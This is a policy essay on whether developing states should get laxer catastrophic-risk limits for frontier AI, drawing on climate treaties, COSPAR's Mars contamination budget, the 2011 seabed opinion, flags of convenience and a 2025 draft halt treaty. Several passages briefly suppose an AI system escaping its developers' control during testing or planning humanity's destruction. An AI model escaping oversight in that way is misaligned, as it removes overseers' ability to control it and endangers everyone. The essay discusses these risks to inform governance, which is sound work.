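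Local harms give outsiders much less reason to object. If a government's AI system wrongly denies people their pensions, the victims are its own citizens. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes leaving such harms to each state and having binding global rules only for loss of control and for the misuse of advanced AI in biological, cyber or military attacks. He compares this to banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and kept regulating other banks themselves.

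Within the binding core, Stauffacher wants the rules to depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it, so poorer states would not get laxer limits. He argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. This is convincing for a ban on releasing a system that can design pandemics. It is less convincing for a broad limit that also stops useful systems whose danger is speculative, so his argument depends on keeping the core narrow.

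### Emissions and single catastrophes

Negotiators could exempt poor countries from emission caps partly because a small emitter does so little harm. Climate damage grows with the world's total emissions over time. If a country that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year doubles its emissions, it adds less than 0.03 percent to an annual world total of nearly 40 billion tonnes. By contrast, an AI laboratory in a country of 5 million people could, in principle, cause as great a catastrophe as one in a country of a billion.

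Governments also have more time to correct a mistake about emissions than one about frontier AI. When Kyoto's exemptions turned out to cover some of the fastest-growing emitters, governments could negotiate a new agreement, although the carbon dioxide already emitted stayed in the air. An AI catastrophe that killed most people might leave no governments to negotiate.

Small AI risks, however, add up much as emissions do. If four host states each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000 and one of them doubled its risk, the total would rise by a quarter. If that state's risk instead rose to 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 26 times as large. No small country could increase the world's carbon emissions that much, whatever its government permitted. Indivisibility is therefore a much stronger objection to a large exemption than to a small one.

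### Permission and capacity

A higher limit creates no risk until a developer uses it. If Malawi had a limit of 1 in 1,000 but no frontier developer, its limit would add nothing to the total risk. Few states host frontier developers, so an exemption for most developing states would now neither harm others nor benefit the states themselves.

This could change during the life of a treaty. A state also needs far less capacity to release a dangerous model than to train one from scratch. A small company that removed the safeguards from a powerful open model and published the result could make its country the weakest link for biological misuse, even if nobody there had trained a frontier system.

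For now, most of the risk comes from the richest host states, so the objection applies to them first. People in Malawi have not consented to the risks that developers in California take. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged vulnerability to be spread across users, other affected people and nearly every sector. The study concludes that even with practical safety measures, the risks would exceed the usual standards for tolerable risk.

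How much a poor state's exemption adds to total risk depends on how much risk other states create. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75 percent. Adding an independent state with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 75.04 percent. That state would account for 97 percent of the total risk only if the other three had each cut their yearly risk to 1 in 100,000. A rich state that cites indivisible risk against a poor one should therefore be able to show that its own developers meet a strict limit.

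*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closest to a numerical tolerance for misuse, naming more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but it set no tolerance for loss of control.

The companies' capability thresholds differ too. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI bases its cyber risk threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the additional harm expected. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold, although the company still evaluates its models for cyber capabilities. Differentiated limits would create this kind of gap between states, and it already exists between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are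 both based in San Francisco.

### A neighbour's laxity as an excuse

One state's lax limit may also tempt others to relax theirs. In the 1960s, scientists worried that spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars and spoil the search for life there. *Planetary Contamination II*, a 1967 American article, argued that no American precautions could push the risk below the level that Soviet practice had already created, so much stricter American rules would raise costs without significantly reducing the risk. It proposed that the United States instead keep the risk it added to some fraction of the Soviet risk.

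Some AI developers use similar reasoning when they assess "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers choose different baselines, including competitors' models, and warns that total risk can rise unnoticed as the baselines shift. In the example with one lax state, any of the three strict states could raise its own risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and truthfully say that it had raised the world's risk by less than 9 percent. If all three did so, the world's risk would rise from about 1 in 970 to about 1 in 770.

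This excuse is mistaken when the risks are independent. A strict state that cuts its own risk by 9 in 100,000 cuts global risk by almost the same amount, whatever its neighbours do. Its effort is wasted only if another state would have caused a catastrophe anyway, and the chance of that in this example is about 1 in 1,000. The precaution therefore achieves 99.9 percent of the reduction in global risk that it would achieve if every neighbour were perfectly safe.

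The excuse that restraint is pointless while others are lax is stronger when the harm has probably happened already. If Soviet probes had contaminated Mars, sterilising American ones would have achieved much less. The excuse is also stronger for biological misuse, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to a laxer one. Even then, a strict developer makes the attacker depend on the lax supplier, which gives other states a single target for pressure.

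### Dividing a fixed total

Governments could agree on a global risk budget and permit some states to create more of the risk than others, even though the harm itself is indivisible. Suppose the budget is 1 in 10,000 a year and there are four host states. Equal shares would be 2.5 in 100,000 each. If one state instead gets four times the share of each of the others, its limit is about 5.7 in 100,000 and theirs are about 1.4 in 100,000, but the total is unchanged.

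The favoured state would have a higher limit, but the world would be no less safe than under equal shares, because the other three states would reduce their limits by 43 percent to make room. India sought something similar in Paris when it asked for more of the remaining carbon space. The fact that a catastrophe would harm everyone is no reason to prefer equal shares, though someone could still object that the budget is too large or that the favoured state gets too many of the benefits.

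The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) once divided a risk among countries. It set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet such as Mars during the period of biological exploration. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), COSPAR allocated 4.4 in 10,000 to the United States, the same to the Soviet Union, and 1.2 in 10,000 to all other countries together. An American official then divided the US share among individual missions.

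COSPAR gave the largest shares of its Mars risk budget to the states with the most rockets, which is roughly the opposite of what a developing country would want from CBDR. If ten other countries had sent probes to Mars, each would have had about 1/37 of a superpower's share. A risk budget can favour latecomers only if those who already have the technology agree to take less.

### Running a risk budget

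COSPAR's greatest difficulty was that it could not measure the risk it was dividing. To calculate the risk from a spacecraft, scientists needed to know how likely a microbe from Earth was to grow on Mars. Their estimates varied by a factor of up to 10 billion between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006).

Much smaller errors would put AI risk over budget. If the risk estimate for one of the three less favoured hosts is ten times too low, that host's real risk is about 14 in 100,000, more than the whole world's allowance. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, questioned whether even very sophisticated people can directly judge probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive numerical limits for AI but found the evidence on biological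 risk too thin to support a limit.

#### Correlated risks

Harrison and North also objected to the assumption that risks are independent. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that Mars is hospitable to microbes from Earth, and that if it is, any microbe released there would thrive. Releasing a thousand microbes is then no more dangerous than releasing one. If each microbe instead had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of thriving, releasing a thousand would carry a risk of nearly 10 percent.

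AI developers in different countries may likewise depend on the same unknown fact. If they train their systems in similar ways, a method of controlling those systems might work for all of them or for none. In the extreme case, the total risk equals the largest single risk. The unequal budget would then produce a total of 5.7 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, and each of the four states could have been allowed the full 1 in 10,000 without pushing the total above that level. Regulators would not know how close they were to this extreme, so they would not know how much risk they could still allocate.

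If each share is accurate, their sum never understates the total risk, however the risks are correlated. But errors in the shares may be correlated too. If all four states use the same safety test and it misses a flaw their systems share, all four estimates will be too low. One state's decisions can also change another's risk. Developers who see a rival receive a larger share may rush to keep up, which can make their own systems more dangerous.

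#### Checking and spending the budget

A budget works only if states can check how much of it others have used. *Planetary Contamination II* argued that the Americans knew too little about how the Soviets had sterilised their spacecraft, and that without better information the United States had no logical choice but to give its own engineers more freedom. A poor host state that suspected the United States or China of exceeding its share could use the same argument to justify loosening its own limits.

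Regulators may be tempted to loosen a risk limit after years without a disaster. NASA reports that the two Viking missions to Mars were first allowed a 7.2 in 100,000 chance each of contaminating the planet, but later received 2 in 10,000 between them because earlier missions had succeeded. AI regulators should be wary of doing the same. Suppose a budget allows a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, and after five uneventful years the hosts have used half of it. If regulators restore the full 1 percent for the remaining five years, the policy allows a total risk of about 1.5 percent over the decade.

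#### New host states

Each new host also shrinks the others' shares. If the hosts have equal shares, a budget of 1 in 10,000 allows each 1 in 100,000 when there are ten hosts and 1 in 400,000 when there are forty. In the unequal example, adding a second favoured state would cut the first one's limit from 5.7 to 3.6 in 100,000 and the other states' limits from 1.4 to 0.9. Existing hosts would therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out, and a poor state that already had a large share would have more to lose than a rich state with a smaller one.

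Governments could reserve shares of the risk budget for states that have no developers yet. If those shares stayed unused, current developers would face stricter limits than the budget required. If states could sell their shares, Malawi might sell its share to the United States. Malawi would get some money, but an American company would create a risk that would not otherwise exist.

#### Categories in place of probabilities

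In 1984, COSPAR stopped using a probability as its central criterion and divided missions into categories by destination and type. A Mars lander had to meet stricter requirements than a spacecraft flying past. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) found no serious disputes between states about compliance since then. It attributed this partly to the small number of countries involved, American leadership and the absence of private missions that raised planetary protection concerns. Frontier AI also involves few host states, but private companies build most of the systems and the two main host states are rivals.

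Limits on AI capabilities resemble COSPAR's categories and are easier to check than probabilities, but they do not give governments a total to divide. If a treaty let one state release a kind of system prohibited everywhere else, the other states would again have to estimate probabilities to show that their stricter domestic rules offset the added danger.

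## The states that could claim a laxer limit, and developers who might move there

A treaty that gave developing states a higher risk limit would need a rule for deciding which states are developing. The choice of rule would hardly matter for Malawi, which has no frontier developer to use the higher limit, but it would matter a great deal for states that climate law treats as developing and that already host frontier AI or have the money, engineers or electricity to host it.

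### Who counts as developing

Annex I of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) lists the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, plus Russia and other former communist states in Europe. UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* describes the remaining parties as mostly developing countries. The annexes do not include China, India, Brazil, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so these seven states are in the same group as Malawi.

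| State | Income per person, 2024 | Income group | AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $74,750 | High | 68 data centres; skilled at testing AI, but no frontier developer |
| UAE | $51,550 | High | 57 data centres; plenty of capital and energy, but foreign chips |
| South Korea | $36,750 | High | Makes much of the memory that AI chips need; several large models |
| Saudi Arabia | $35,570 | High | 60 data centres; a state-backed AI company, HUMAIN |
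| China | about $13,700 | Upper-middle | One of the two main host states; about 369 data centres |
| Brazil | about $10,000 | Upper-middle | 214 data centres; a public AI plan worth 23 billion reais |
| India | about $2,700 | Lower-middle | 296 data centres; a national programme with over 38,000 AI chips |

The incomes are World Bank estimates, taken from *List of countries by GNI (nominal) per capita* and, for Singapore, from BusinessWorld. The data centre counts come from *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. Average income in the UAE is higher than in Britain or France, and South Korea's is slightly higher than Japan's. Yet the convention requires Britain, France and Japan, but not the UAE or South Korea, to help pay for other countries' climate policies.

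In *A Matter of principle*, a Dutch study of China's status in the climate talks, Van Schaik, Dams and Pauw (2025) blame the lack of criteria for who counts as developed. Countries described themselves as developed or developing, and no rule reclassified them when they became rich. The few later additions to Annex I include Malta in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013, both after joining the European Union.

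The World Bank at least updates its income groups every July, using the previous year's income per person. None of the seven states moved in 2026. But a revised statistic can move a country near a threshold into a different group. Togo rose from the low-income group that year mainly because a census had reduced its estimated population by 11.7 percent, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. If income groups determined risk limits, a census could make a country's limit ten times stricter.

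Which of the seven states could claim the exemption would depend on the test negotiators chose. All seven qualify under the climate convention's lists. If the treaty excluded high-income economies, China, India and Brazil would remain. China, one of the two states behind the most powerful models, would then have a laxer limit at least until its income passed the threshold, which van Schaik and colleagues expect within a few years. If the treaty also excluded the main host states, only India and Brazil would remain.

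If host states were excluded from the exemption, India would lose it as soon as an Indian company reached the frontier, just when it became useful. But if India kept the exemption, it would host frontier development under a laxer limit than other host states, and everyone would share the added risk.

### China's statement at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no legal definition of a developing country, so members declare their own status, as Kommerskollegium's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* explains. Members that declare themselves developing countries can ask for "special and differential treatment", such as more time to comply, smaller commitments and help building capacity. In 2019 China, India, South Africa and Venezuela defended self-declaration as the most appropriate approach, according to Raja's *The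 continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (2019). The United States wanted to distinguish between richer and poorer developing countries.

On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that this removed a point of contention with the United States. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it "a pivotal moment".

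However, China's delegate in Geneva, Li Yihong, told reporters the next day that China remained a developing country in the WTO and everywhere else. China also kept its special rights under existing WTO agreements and its rights in other international forums, as Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) reports. China wrote in its position paper that the decision "does not constitute any precedent" for its treatment under any other treaty. Kanth's *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status* (2025) quotes the paper and reports that several unnamed negotiators think the concession may not mean much, because few WTO negotiations are taking place.

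China therefore remains free to claim developing status in negotiations on an AI treaty, but it would not necessarily demand a higher risk limit. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that the status is a matter of principle for China, which may give up the benefits more readily than the name. In talks on fishing subsidies, for example, China offered to forgo special treatment if the agreement dealt with its main concerns. AI negotiators could likewise leave China's status alone and ask it to accept the ordinary limit. They would need to write that promise into the treaty, because a commitment that a government makes alone, like China's WTO decision, is usually easier to take back.

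Van Schaik and colleagues advise European governments to raise the status of other countries first, including Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the UAE. This is sensible for AI too, because it is much harder to explain why Singapore needs a laxer limit than why India might.

### Differences within the Global South

Although their report comes from a Chinese university, Cai and Guan reject the idea that the Global South is one bloc. They sort its countries into four types by what each can do with AI and what it wants from AI governance.

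- "Development-first" countries, such as Nigeria and Rwanda, want AI for farming, health and schools but lack computing power and regulators.
- "Rule-balancing" countries, mostly in South-East Asia, coordinate through voluntary regional guidelines.
- "Sovereignty-shaping" countries, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, have enough money, people or influence to pursue rules of their own.
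- "External-embedding" countries, such as Fiji, mostly adopt rules that others have written.

The types differ greatly. Rwanda has about three data centres, and 32 percent of its people use the internet. In the UAE, nearly everyone uses the internet and more than half the population uses generative AI. Cai and Guan call the UAE and Saudi Arabia "capital-driven hub states", which use energy revenues and state investment funds to attract computing power and foreign partners. India and Brazil put more effort into shaping international rules and providing public digital services.

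A laxer limit that diplomats won in Rwanda's name would therefore be far more useful to the UAE than to Rwanda. Cai and Guan warn that India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE can speak for poorer countries while pursuing their own industrial advantage, and are "not necessarily faithful agents of the South's collective interests". The four may be sincere, but any government with a promising AI industry has interests that Rwanda does not share.

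Climate negotiating groups are no better guide to what countries want. Singapore belongs to the group of small island states, according to UNFCCC (2025), although its economy is very different from Tuvalu's. Saudi Arabia chairs the Arab group, which includes both the UAE and Yemen.

Cai and Guan report that countries prioritizing development resist reducing AI governance to frontier safety and expensive compliance. But these countries are years from having a frontier developer. The report recommends giving them phased rules, shared testing tools and access to computing power, and does not propose that any state accept a higher risk of catastrophe.

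The report's figures also show how hard it would be to base a treaty on AI capacity. Indonesia has 198 data centres and Singapore has 68, but this doesn't mean Indonesia is three times as capable, because the count ignores how large the buildings are and what is in them. The count itself is also uncertain, since the report gives two totals for the United States, more than 5,400 and more than 4,438, from different sources. Egypt earned a perfect score for AI policy in one index of government readiness, but it has about 13 data centres and ranks 86th in the world for innovation. A treaty would do better to measure the computing power that developers in a state can use to train a model. Governments would have to inspect that computing power, because a state that wanted to keep its exemption would have a reason to underreport it.

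### What their own rules require

South Korea is one of these states, but its domestic rules suggest that it does not want to accept more catastrophic risk than others. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to manage safety incidents. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses almost the same threshold. The Korean penalties are weak, though. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

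China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies whose public services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the regime concerns political content, and the rules exempt systems that are not offered to the public in China. A system could therefore become dangerous inside a laboratory without breaching them. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help make weapons, but it is only guidance.

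Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025, as Cai and Guan report. The Senate's version would ban some uses of AI and require assessments of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. India has chosen to rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, consistent with its 2025 guidelines, which favor innovation. Singapore offers companies voluntary frameworks and a testing toolkit, AI Verify. Saudi Arabia has published ethics principles, and the UAE has a national strategy and a minister for AI, but at the start of 2026 neither had a dedicated law on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

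None of the seven states has set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, lax or otherwise. South Korea, which is among the best placed to build advanced models, has adopted duties much like those of a rich Western jurisdiction. The Gulf states have left developers more room, but they may just not have written the rules yet. A developer could take advantage of such a gap whether or not the government intended it.

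### The seabed opinion of 2011

An international court has already considered whether poorer states may supervise a hazardous industry, deep-sea mining, less strictly than richer ones. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and a company needs a state sponsor to mine it. The sponsor must make sure the company obeys the rules, much as a host state would have to make sure its developers stayed within a risk limit.

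In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, which wanted to explore for lumps of metal on the ocean floor. The company then belonged to Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian mining firm. The site was in an area that the convention reserves for developing states and the international authority that manages the seabed.

Nauru worried about what it would owe if something went wrong. It told the authority that it had neither the money nor the technology to mine alone and had to work with private companies. It argued that a state that permits a mine on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment, but a sponsor at sea could face "losing more than it actually has". Nauru asked for guidance on its liability so that it could decide whether to take part. It did not ask for permission to let the company pollute more. The authority's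 council replaced Nauru's questions with three more abstract ones and sent them to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg.

#### The ruling

The Chamber's answer, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), began with the convention's provisions for developing countries. The preamble refers to their special interests and needs, and Article 148 promotes their participation in seabed mining, but only "as specifically provided for" in the relevant part of the convention. The judges concluded that developing states get no general preference beyond the advantages listed in that part, which include reserved sites, training, technology transfers and special consideration when the proceeds are shared.

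The convention's general provisions on a sponsor's responsibilities and liability set no easier standard for developing states, so the Chamber held that they apply equally to all sponsors.

It then gave a practical reason for welcoming this result. If poorer sponsors had lighter duties, companies from rich states could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get "less burdensome regulations and controls". The judges feared that if such sponsors "of convenience" multiplied, the strictest environmental standards would no longer apply equally everywhere. This danger was easy to imagine because Nauru had a foreign-owned company.

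The Chamber did allow some differences between states. The mining regulations require sponsoring states to take a precautionary approach, and they refer to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states do so "according to their capabilities". The precautionary requirements may therefore be stricter for developed states than for developing ones. This does not apply to the separate duty to follow "best environmental practices", which the regulations do not tie to capability.

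The judges also called the word "capabilities" only a broad and imprecise reference to the differences between developed and developing states. They said a specific situation turns on the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to a given state in the relevant field. If a court took the same view of AI, China could hardly plead a lack of expertise, whatever its status in climate law, and neither could Singapore.

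Nauru got a fairly reassuring answer on liability. A sponsor is not liable for a company's violations if it has adopted suitable laws and administrative measures to make the company comply. A poor state can thus avoid a ruinous bill, but only by supervising the company properly, which costs money. The Chamber added that developing states should receive the help they need, including training.

#### Whether the reasoning applies to AI

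A supporter of differentiated limits can reply that the Chamber was interpreting one treaty. It found no easier standard for poor sponsors because the negotiators had not written one, and it noted that rules on sponsors' direct obligations could treat developed and developing states differently. An AI treaty could write in a higher limit for developing host states, and a court following the Chamber's method would then have to apply that limit. The opinion was also only advisory and has no authority over AI.

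That reply is right about the law, but the warning about convenience concerns how companies behave. If a lighter duty attracts companies that want to avoid a heavier one, it will do so whether it comes from a court's interpretation or a treaty's clear words. The warning was a prediction, though, and the passage gives no example of a company that had moved for this reason. How much the warning should worry AI negotiators depends on whether companies do move.

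The Metals Company, also Canadian, now owns Nauru's company, and it grew impatient with the slow international negotiations over mining rules. In April 2025 its American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine in international waters under American law. The United States has never joined the convention, so it isn't bound by the equal duties the convention places on sponsors. The company was looking for an easier route in one of the world's richest countries. An AI ceiling that left out the United States or China would have the same weakness, even if it gave poor states no exemption.

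### Flags of convenience

For about a century, shipping has had the problem the Chamber feared. A ship takes the nationality of the state where its owner registers it, and that state has the main responsibility for the ship's safety. Many states register ships that have no other connection to them. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity, although most of the owners are in countries such as Greece, China and Japan.

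Owners choose these flags largely for low taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper foreign crews, but some have also wanted weak inspections. Serious harm can fall on countries that collect none of the registration fees. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil, polluting the French coast.

European governments responded in 1982, when the maritime authorities of 14 countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. The main treaties on safety and pollution at sea require port states to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from states that have not joined. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in a state outside these treaties if the ship has to call at a port in a state that has joined, such as Rotterdam.

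Port inspections have made it harder for shipowners to neglect safety by using a flag of convenience. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have had good inspection records in Europe in recent years, partly because owners do not want a flag that gets their ships detained. Their registries still compete on taxes and service. A state can attract foreign companies without offering them lower safety standards, especially if other states check the companies' safety.

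Governments could treat AI systems somewhat like ships and refuse entry to any that had not met the common limit, wherever the developer was based. The European Union's AI Act already works partly this way, since its duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply to foreign companies that offer such models in Europe. A developer in a lax state therefore has a strong reason to comply if it wants European customers.

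But a dangerous AI system can cause harm without entering a regulated market. It could escape its developers' control during testing, before anyone offers it for sale. A criminal in Europe could also download a published model from a server in another country without asking a regulator. Controls on market entry would therefore work better against commercial systems than against some of the catastrophes that a risk limit is supposed to prevent.

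Advanced chips are a better equivalent of the port. A developer needs them to train a frontier model, and only a few companies can supply them. States that control the supply could require every data centre that buys large numbers of chips to meet the same safety conditions. The United States already attaches conditions to some exports, though mainly to keep chips from its rivals.

### Why developers build abroad

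AI companies have begun to build large data centres in several of the states that could claim a laxer limit. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In October Google announced that it would invest about $15 billion over five years in a data centre hub in southern India.

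Cai and Guan list the UAE's advantages as capital, secure energy, the ability to attract foreign talent and quick government decisions. Quick decisions might include granting a building permit that would take years in California, which is a kind of regulatory advantage but not the same as permission to run a more dangerous model.

The UAE also lacks full control over what it hosts, because it depends on foreign suppliers for its main chips and models. In November 2025 the US government authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 in the UAE and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. If the UAE offered a risk limit that the US considered reckless, the US could stop further shipments.

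Saudi Arabia has tried to attract foreign customers by offering them their own law. A draft published in April 2025 would let certain data centres on Saudi soil operate under another country's law, rather like embassies for data. A foreign government using one of these centres could keep its own rules, unlike a shipowner who leaves his country's rules behind by registering in Liberia. The draft mainly concerns data, but it suggests that customers may value familiar rules more than weak ones.

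Developers also build in rich countries with strict laws if the electricity supply suits them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre in northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap and the climate helps with cooling. Lax rules cannot make up for poor infrastructure. Building a data centre in Nigeria costs about $15 million per megawatt, according to Cai and Guan, so a modest site of 200 megawatts would cost about $3 billion, and its owners would still need to find a reliable source of power.

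Some companies, however, have moved because of rules. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and resumed in 2022 under tighter conditions. Much of the growth went to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia. Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Both cases show that companies can move computing across a border fairly quickly when the rules at home become a serious obstacle, although neither involved a limit on catastrophic risk.

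The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore suggests that power, capital and chips were the main attractions for developers. It is a weaker guide to what they would do under a binding limit, because they did not face one. Suppose a strict limit delayed an American company's next model by a year, and a competitor could train a similar one in a state with a limit ten times higher. A year's lead could be worth far more than cheaper electricity, so the company might move. The countries with the best power and the most capital would be obvious destinations. Among the seven, the UAE and Saudi Arabia fit that description better than India or Brazil, although the argument from poverty applies to them least.

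A developer can also move its computers without moving much else. If an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi, its engineers may stay in San Francisco and its managers remain subject to American law. A treaty could require the company to obey the stricter of the two states' limits. Renting computers in a laxer state would then not be enough to qualify for that state's limit, and the company would have to move its headquarters or sell the project to a local firm.

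The law of the sea convention has a rule against that kind of arrangement. A company can use the reserved mining sites only if a developing state sponsors and effectively controls it. A similar test for AI would keep the higher limit for companies that the host state effectively controlled. The test would be hard to apply to a company like G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi but accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024 and gave Microsoft's president a seat on its board. Regulators would have to find out who chose what to train, who could copy the weights and who could shut the system down. They could avoid most of these questions by applying the same limit to any system with the same capabilities, whoever owned it.

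## Uniform ceilings and the advantage of those already ahead

If every system with the same capabilities faced the same limit, developers could not escape it by moving to another country. But followers could still complain about the timing, because the leaders built their systems when no international rule restrained them. If governments now agree that nobody may go further, the leaders keep what they have, and only the followers have to give up their plans.

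In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of something similar in trade. He argued that Britain had protected its industries while they were weak, then begun to preach free trade once few countries could compete with them. He compared this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder.

Officials in Washington and Beijing could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still write a rule that makes their own lead permanent. Their governments would probably also supply many of the inspectors, since few others know how to examine a frontier system. A country that is behind would then need its rivals' permission to catch up, although its people had shared the danger while the leaders raced ahead. This is a serious objection to some ceilings, but it does not apply to others.

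### How different ceilings affect a lead

Suppose a leading state's AI systems have a capability of 100 on an invented scale, and a follower's have reached 60. The table shows how four kinds of ceiling would affect the gap of 40.

| Ceiling | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system above 100 | Stops at 100 | Can rise to 100 | Can close |
| No new training, but existing systems stay | Keeps 100 | Stays at 60 | Fixed at 40 |
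| No new system without costly proof of safety | Can keep rising at little cost | Can rise only at great cost | Probably grows |
| No system above 50, including existing ones | Falls to 50 | Falls to 50 | Disappears |

The charge is wrong about the cap at 100, which restrains only the leader until the follower catches up. The leader would still have more customers, more experience and its early profits, but it could not use them to build something better.

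The charge is correct for a ban on new training that spares existing systems. Governments could soften the ban by allowing new systems up to 80. The follower could then halve the gap but not close it.

The leader loses the most under a halt that also requires withdrawing existing systems. With a maximum of 50, the leader loses half its capability and the follower loses a sixth. If governments withdrew everything, the leader would lose all 100 and the follower all 60. A government that proposes this may be mistaken, but it can hardly be trying to protect its own lead.

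The demand for proof looks the most even-handed but may be the hardest on small developers. If showing that a new system is within the risk limit cost $50 million, a leader with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.5 percent of it, while a follower with a $200 million budget would spend 25 percent. Some of the cost would be about as high for a small developer as for a large one, because testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes much the same experts and laboratories regardless of who built it.

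Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, a $50 million proof would cost the company about eleven hours of spending. In 2023 it spent $433 million, so the same proof would have taken more than a tenth of its computing budget for the year. A developer that is now where Anthropic was in 2023 would face a burden that Anthropic did not face at that size.

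### A draft agreement from 2025

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft of a treaty to halt progress at the frontier, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

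The draft would make it illegal to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and supervision, and below 10²² training would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the best in the world in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would start slightly below the frontier of that time.

Existing models could stay in use, even if training them had taken more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. Their owners could train them further, using no more than 10²³ additional operations. The draft is therefore close to the second ceiling in the table. A state whose developers had passed 10²⁴ before the deadline would keep systems that no other state could build.

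Scher and colleagues spared these models for practical reasons. Many developers had already published their weights, so nobody could stop people from using them, and the systems of 2025 did not seem dangerous enough to justify losing their benefits. The published weights also help states that are behind, because any state can download them. The draft mainly locks in the gap in models that companies keep to themselves.

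They would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. This is a problem for the cap at 100, the ceiling that is best for followers. Inspectors could test a model repeatedly during training, but if it jumped from 95 to 110 between two tests, a model above the cap would already exist.

#### States without frontier AI

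A state with no frontier developer would gain something by joining. Members could buy AI chips under a presumption of approval and run existing models on them, while non-members would normally get no chips. The draft also encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and the treaty's technical body could exempt some of this work from the training limits.

The same state would have very little say. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. The council could admit other members and amend the treaty by itself, while treaty members outside it could only make recommendations. Countries would need the council's consent to import equipment for making AI chips. Inspections of suspicious sites would also need consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory,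 although each would also be watching the other with its own intelligence services.

The rules would apply to models well below the frontier. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² training operations in about a week. If a university in Ghana wanted to train a model on them for two weeks, American and Chinese inspectors would have to come to the site and approve it in writing, and either could refuse.

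Ghana would also face limits if it stayed out. The draft allows members to act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, by attacking the data centres.

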